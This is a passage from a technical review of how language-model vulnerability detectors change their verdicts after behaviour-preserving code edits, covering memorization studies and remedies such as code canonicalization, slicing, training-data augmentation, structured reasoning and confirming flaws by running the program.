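A model may give a wrong verdict even when its internal states contain relevant information. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) gave three recent open models functions from PrimeVul, along with context such as where the program calls each function. They compared the models' yes-or-no verdicts with those of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. The probe was right 58.9% to 60.0% of the time. The models' direct verdicts were 7.4 to 8.7 points less accurate, which put them close to guessing. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the probe labelled both functions correctly in 22.3%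 of vulnerable-patched pairs and got both wrong in only 2.3%.

Lbath and Amini trained the probe on pairs of unpatched and patched code, so it may have learned general signs of a patch, such as an extra check. It could still help explain flips. If an edit changed the verdict but not the probe's score, the edit probably disrupted how the model used the information rather than how it read the code.

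Random variation cannot explain a consistent change in the average, such as the gap that persisted when Zhu and colleagues repeated their CyberGym runs. Some individual tasks may still have had close to a 50% chance of success, but identifying them would require a success rate for each task.

### Recall of familiar code

In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that models fix faulty Java functions from memory. They used bugs from Defects4J, which is old and widely copied, and GitBug-Java, which dates from 2023. They prompted each model ten times with the original function and ten times with a version that combined edits such as synonyms for names, rewritten loops and swapped branches. The table gives the share of prompts that produced a fix that passed the project's tests, for the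 three models tested on both sets of bugs.

| Model | Defects4J | GitBug-Java |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% → 72.4% (409 bugs) | 68.1% → 68.4% (37 bugs) |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% → 61.9% (349 bugs) | 50.6% → 52.4% (17 bugs) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.2% → 51.4% (279 bugs) | 55.3% → 46.7% (15 bugs) |

All seven models did worse on the edited version of Defects4J, by 4.0 to 16.0 points. Claude and GPT-4o did no worse on the edited version of GitBug-Java, a newer set of bugs, which fits the idea that the Defects4J losses came from broken recall. But GitBug-Java is very small. If GPT-4o had gone from always fixing one of its 17 bugs to never fixing it, its average would have fallen by six points. GPT-4o-mini lost more on the newer bugs than on the older ones. The models' training data ran until October or November 2023, so the models may have seen some of the "new" bugs.

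De Koning and colleagues measured how familiar each original file was to four open models by averaging −log(probability) over its tokens, with each token's probability based on the tokens before it. A lower average means the text is easier to predict. The edits caused the largest losses for the most predictable fifth of the bugs. This fits with recall of training data, although simple, conventional code is also easy to predict. In three of the four models, the losses rose again for the least predictable fifth. Recall is an unlikely cause there, and they suggest that the models' verdicts on unfamiliar code were uncertain, so edits changed them more easily.

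Part of the losses on Defects4J must come from how the researchers chose the bugs. They kept only those that a model had fixed at least once in its ten attempts on the original code. Suppose that StarCoder2 had a 6.1% chance of fixing each bug, with or without the edits. Among bugs with at least one success in ten attempts, its average success rate would be

0.061 / (1 − 0.939^10) ≈ 13%,

and it would fall back to 6.1% on the edited versions. The actual figures were 13.9% and 6.1%, so selection alone could explain nearly all of StarCoder2's loss. It matters less for Claude and GPT-4o, which fixed most of their selected bugs repeatedly. De Koning and colleagues also report that the losses were largest on "easy" bugs, those with an original success rate of at least 70%. Grouping bugs by their original results causes the same problem, since a rate near 100% has little room to go anywhere but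 down.

An evaluator could run the same comparison on vulnerability verdicts, using flaws disclosed before and after the model's training ended. The two sets would need to be similar in difficulty and large enough to detect a difference of a few points.

### Lost information, unfamiliar code and extra text

A random name removes information and also makes the code look odd, so either effect could cause a flip after random renaming. Testing four new names for `len` in `show_name` would distinguish the two effects.

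| | Common in real code | Rare in real code |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | `length` | `src_octet_tally` |
| Uninformative | `x` | `qzv7` |

The flips should occur with `x` and `qzv7` if lost information causes them, and with `src_octet_tally` and `qzv7` if unfamiliarity does.

Existing studies cover only parts of this table. Imgrund and colleagues accept that their random names removed useful information, because developers choose names deliberately. De Koning and colleagues used synonyms and found that renaming alone rarely hurt repair. We would expect this if the information in names mattered more than the exact words, but they did not try random names. Gemma 2, however, did worse after synonym renaming alone, which looks more like dependence on particular words.

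In the CyberGym experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol regained much of the success it had lost to renaming when it could rewrite the code first. It chose the new names itself, so exact recall of the original text is unlikely to explain the improvement. The agent could apparently recover enough of the missing information from the rest of the code. But it also had a separate budget for the rewriting, and the extra time spent with the code may have helped.

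Some evidence suggests that unfamiliar forms matter even when an edit removes no information. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the edit most consistently linked to failed repairs was turning `else if (b)` into `else { if (b) ... }`, which in Java adds little more than a pair of braces. Broken recall would also explain this. De Koning and colleagues tested many edits and combinations of edits, so some links will have appeared by chance.

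Imgrund and colleagues also cite unfamiliarity. They trained a version of CodeT5+ on code with its layout removed and every token separated by spaces, and it scored only 59.5% on the original functions. They attribute the low score to the difference between this format and the ordinary code in CodeT5+'s initial training. But the format also removed any clues in the layout, and that loss is enough to explain the score, since the standard version scored almost exactly the same after reformatting.

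Two experiments with agents gave opposite results on whether extra code does more harm than renaming. In the capture-the-flag challenges, loops that never run did more harm than renaming, and most failures came at the token limit, which suggests that the extra code made the analysis too long. In the CyberGym experiment, renaming did more harm than dead code, and failed runs were shorter than successful ones, so longer analysis cannot be the main cause of failure there. The added code could still have given the agent a false lead, which an evaluator can look for by checking whether the agent's record or explanation mentions that code.

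### Stable verdicts

The absence of flips is just as ambiguous. The classifier that Weissberg and colleagues built from 23 counts would never flip its verdict when a variable was renamed or white space was added, because neither edit changes its input. It did about as well as the best fine-tuned model on PrimeVul, yet it cannot determine whether a particular buffer is too small. ReVeal was stable under reformatting for a similar reason, since converting code to a graph discards most of the layout. But its accuracy was only 64%, and obfuscation reduced it to chance level.

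A language model can give the same verdict before and after an edit and be wrong both times. Some detectors in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* flagged nearly every patched function as vulnerable, and would look robust if they kept doing so after the functions were edited.

A model would give better evidence of understanding if it kept its verdict after behaviour-preserving edits, changed it after the patch and named the right cause each time. A model that had memorised a published fix could also pass this test, so the function and its patch should both be new to the model.

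## Reducing flips

A remedy can make verdicts steadier without making them more accurate. An evaluator should therefore check both whether the model flips less on edited code and whether it still gives different verdicts to a vulnerable function and its patched version. Most published studies of the remedies below measured detection but did not count flips.

### Putting code into a standard form

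The easiest remedy is to convert every function to a standard form before giving it to the model. A formatter sets the layout, and other tools delete code that can never run and replace the programmer's names with numbered ones. If the original and edited versions come out identical, the flip rate drops to the rate at which verdicts change when the model is rerun on the same input, which is zero for a deterministic detector.

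The original `show_name` would come out like this:

```c
void f1(const char *a1, size_t a2)
{
    char v1[16];
    if (a2 <= 16) {
        names_seen += 1;
        bytes_seen += a2;
        memcpy(v1, a1, a2);
        v1[a2] = '\0';
        puts(v1);
    }
}
```

The renamed version, the reformatted version and the one with the `if (0)` branch would produce identical text. The patched version would still differ, because its check uses `<`. The tools should delete unreachable code before they number the names, since a variable in a dead branch would otherwise take a number and shift the numbers after it.

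The swapped counter updates would remain. To undo that edit, a tool would have to sort independent statements into a fixed order, and a mistake about which statements are independent could change what the program does. A dead branch can also remain if its condition is less obvious than `0`. The condition `len * (len + 1) % 2 == 1` is never true, because the product of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, but a simple tool may not detect this. Refactorings are even harder to undo. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that rewrote the code before searching it recovered far more of its lost success on simple edits than on refactorings.

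Numbered names remove false hints such as "non_vulnerable_func", which made the chat models in SecLLMHolmes lose more correct answers than any other edit did. But they also remove accurate information. GPT-4o raised more false alarms after Johnson and colleagues renamed the identifiers in their Java programs, and numbered names might have the same effect on all the code it reads. If accuracy falls, the evaluator can still format the code and remove dead code but keep the original names.

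*Enhancing Large Language Models with Faster Code Preprocessing for Vulnerability Detection* (Gonçalves, Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this job called SCoPE2. It standardises names and strings and removes comments, but it does not remove dead code or sort statements. It processed 1,000 C and C++ functions in 6 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 42 seconds for the previous version, so it adds negligible processing time. A small Llama 3.2 model fine-tuned on the output had an F1 of 67%, up from 66% with the old version. Gonçalves and colleagues did not compare this with unprocessed code or test the model on edited functions, so we cannot tell from this result whether standardising reduces flips or improves detection.

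Standardising strings can erase the difference between vulnerable and patched code. For example, `scanf("%16s", buf)` can read 16 characters into a 16-byte buffer and then write a zero byte one place past the end. Changing `%16s` to `%15s` fixes this, but if a tool replaces both strings with the same placeholder, the two versions become identical. SCoPE2 lets users choose which changes to apply, so they can leave strings unchanged.

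### Extracting the relevant statements

The counter updates in `show_name` don't affect the flaw, so another option is to leave them out of the model's input. A slice contains only the statements that can affect a chosen operation, by supplying its data or deciding whether it runs. Tracing back from the line that writes the zero byte leads to the length check, the parameter `len` and the 16-byte buffer. A correct slice omits both counter updates, so their order no longer matters, and the `if (0)` branch, which could only have changed a counter. It keeps the code's own names, so renaming can still change the verdict.

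LLMxCPG, the detector by Lekssays and colleagues, extracts slices from a code property graph. This graph combines a program's grammatical structure, the order in which its statements can run, and the dependencies between them. The detector works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the code and writes a search query for the graph.
2. Joern, a program analysis tool, runs the query and returns paths along which data could reach a dangerous operation.
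3. Joern finds the other variables on those lines and traces backwards to collect everything that affects the path or the variables.
4. A second language model labels the resulting slice vulnerable or safe.

The slices were 68% shorter than the original code on PrimeVul and 91% shorter on a dataset of larger, multi-function samples. The main computational demands are running two models with 32 billion parameters each and building a graph for every program.

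Lekssays and colleagues tested four edits on 40 vulnerable and 40 safe functions from PrimeVul. The counts in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Edit | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 62.1% |
| Remove comments | 18 | 0 | 62.1% |
| Rename parameters | 19 | 0 | 64.4% |
| Add unreachable code | 13 | 0 | 49.1% |
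| Move code into a separate function | 27 | 13 | 67.5% |

Lekssays and colleagues describe a trade-off on PrimeVul in which edits lowered precision and raised recall, but only moving the code into a separate function both lowered precision and raised recall. That edit changed at least 22 of the 80 verdicts (27.5%), although F1 rose by more than five points.

Renaming had little effect on the detector's results on PrimeVul but a large effect on SVEN, a collection of real security fixes that the detector had not trained on. After Lekssays and colleagues renamed the parameters, the detector flagged 70% of SVEN's vulnerable functions, down from 95%, so at least a quarter of its verdicts on those functions must have flipped.

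Lekssays and colleagues edited the slices, not the original source code, so these results do not show how well slicing removes the effects of edits. The slicer would normally remove unreachable code, but here the code was added after slicing. A better test would edit the source and extract a new slice. The result could be better or worse, since an edit might also change the query that the first model writes. When experts examined 25 wrong verdicts, they found that 40% of the queries had looked for the wrong type of weakness and another 32% had missed essential context.

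Slicing may improve detection. Without it, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 48.8% on PrimeVul and from 60.2% to 50.8% on SVEN. But the second model had been trained on slices, so whole functions differed from its training data. A fair comparison would use another copy trained on whole functions.

Conventional analysis tools can be sensitive to edits too. In *Impact of Code Transformation on Detection of Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, Tran and Vo (2024) found that Slither, a tool for checking blockchain programs, detected every example of one type of flaw but missed 10.6% after they swapped the branches of `if` statements.

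### Training on edited copies

A team that trains its own detector can add edited copies of each function to the training data, with the same label as the original. The detector should then learn that the edits do not affect the answer. The largest example is now history. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Pre-Trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection via Semantic-Preserving Data Augmentation*, generated 3,233,635 new samples from the 188,636 functions in Big-Vul. They wanted edits that programmers might naturally make. They mention seven rules but list six:

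- Split a long expression into steps with temporary variables.
- Negate an `if` condition and swap its branches.
- Write `i += 3` as `i = i + 3`.
- Split a combined `if` condition into separate conditions.
- Turn a comparison around, so that `i <= j` becomes `j >= i`.
- Convert between `while` and `for` loops.

None of the four edits to `show_name` is on this list.

Generating the copies took 33 hours. Qi and colleagues checked 200 by hand and found no errors, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. They used only a small part of the collection to triple a balanced training set, from 7,631 samples each of vulnerable and safe code to 22,893 of each. The table compares detectors trained on the original and enlarged sets.

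| Detector | Accuracy | Vulnerable functions found |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 66.8% → 75.5% | 48.0% → 71.9% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 63.2% → 73.3% | 33.8% → 66.7% |
| UniXcoder | 74.7% → 75.1% | 66.6% → 67.1% |
| PDBERT | 73.7% → 73.8% | 63.5% → 61.3% |

The two weaker detectors, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, improved a lot, while UniXcoder and PDBERT hardly changed. Qi and colleagues suggest that UniXcoder and PDBERT had already learned about program structure in their initial training. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT may instead have just needed more training, since tripling the size of the training set triples the number of updates per pass. Training on the original functions repeated three times would have tested this.

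The test functions were all unedited, so these figures measure detection and do not show whether the detectors flipped less. Even if they did, the stability might not extend to other edits, because Risse and Böhme found that training on one edit gave no protection against a different one. A short search found no later test of vulnerability detectors on edits absent from their training, although one may exist. A team that tries this remedy should leave a whole family of edits, such as all forms of renaming, out of the training data and test on that family.

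A related method, contrastive learning, trains a model to give similar internal representations to examples that belong together and different ones to examples that do not. A function would belong with its renamed copy but not with its patched version. Kaniewski and colleagues report in their review that models trained this way still often fail to separate vulnerable code from safe code.

Another way to use edited copies, without retraining the detector, is to combine its verdicts on several versions of a function, but Hort and colleagues found no improvement from this.

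### Training the model to cite facts about the code

DAGVUL, a training method from *Beyond True or False*, makes a model write its reasoning as a network of steps. The first steps may contain only facts that appear in the code. Each later step must name the earlier steps it depends on, and the last gives the verdict. For `show_name`, the steps might be:

1. The buffer has 16 bytes.
2. The check admits lengths up to 16.
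3. The function writes a zero byte at the position given by the length.
4. From steps 1, 2 and 3, a length of 16 puts the zero byte one place past the end.
5. From step 4, the function is vulnerable.

All five steps remain true after each of the four edits, so a model that really reasoned this way should not flip its verdict. The patch changes step 2 and therefore the conclusion.

Lu and colleagues began with about 5,000 real vulnerabilities and a written cause for each. They had DeepSeek-R1 write out reasoning and convert it into networks, which produced 8,157 training examples. They trained models on these examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each problem many times and learns from the attempts that earn rewards. They gave separate rewards for reasoning in which every path led to a verdict and for a conclusion that matched the known cause. The training ran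 on a server with eight graphics processors, which most teams would probably find easier to get than thousands of verified causes.

The test used 114 functions from SVEN, half of them vulnerable. Before DAGVUL training, Qwen3-8B, given a basic prompt and reasoning step by step, correctly explained 44 of the 57 flaws and raised 33 false alarms. After training, it correctly explained 33 flaws and raised three false alarms. These counts follow from the published precision and recall. Its reasoning F1 rose from 65.7% to 71.0%, but whether that is better depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do.

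The network format seems to have contributed to the improvement, since the same model had a reasoning F1 of only 58.1% after similar reinforcement learning with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Even after training, though, about 27% of Qwen's answers contained a reasoning path that never reached a verdict.

Lu and colleagues tested only the ten ready-made models from the first part of the study on edited code, not DAGVUL. DAGVUL may reduce flips, but no result shows that it does. Even a lower flip rate might only mean that the trained Qwen flags fewer functions.

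### Confirming findings by running the program

The remedy that takes the most work is to accept a "vulnerable" verdict only if someone can trigger the flaw. Asking the model to check its own answer takes much less work but is less reliable. Kaniewski and colleagues cite studies in which models that checked their own answers made wrong corrections, contradicted themselves and invented justifications.

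Developers can confirm the bug in `show_name` by building the program with AddressSanitizer and passing in a 16-character name. The tool should report the stray write in all five versions. A confirmed finding is very stable because developers can save the input and rerun it after each code change without asking the model. They may have to adapt the saved input if an edit changes how the program reads it.

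Finding a working input is difficult. Running a program tests only the paths that the chosen inputs reach, so a run without an error does not show that the code is safe. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment had to produce a working input, and they still succeeded less often on edited code. Building the project and searching for inputs also takes work. Some flaws, such as a missing permission check, cause no crash, so the tester has to define what counts as a successful attack.

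Confirmation can reduce flips without finding more flaws, as the invented example of 200 functions shows. Renaming flipped 50 verdicts, 20 on vulnerable functions and 30 on safe ones. Suppose confirmation succeeds for every vulnerable function the model flags and rejects every false alarm. All the safe functions are then labelled safe before and after the renaming, so their 30 flips disappear and the flip rate falls from 25% to 10%. The model still misses 30 vulnerable functions before the renaming and 40 after.
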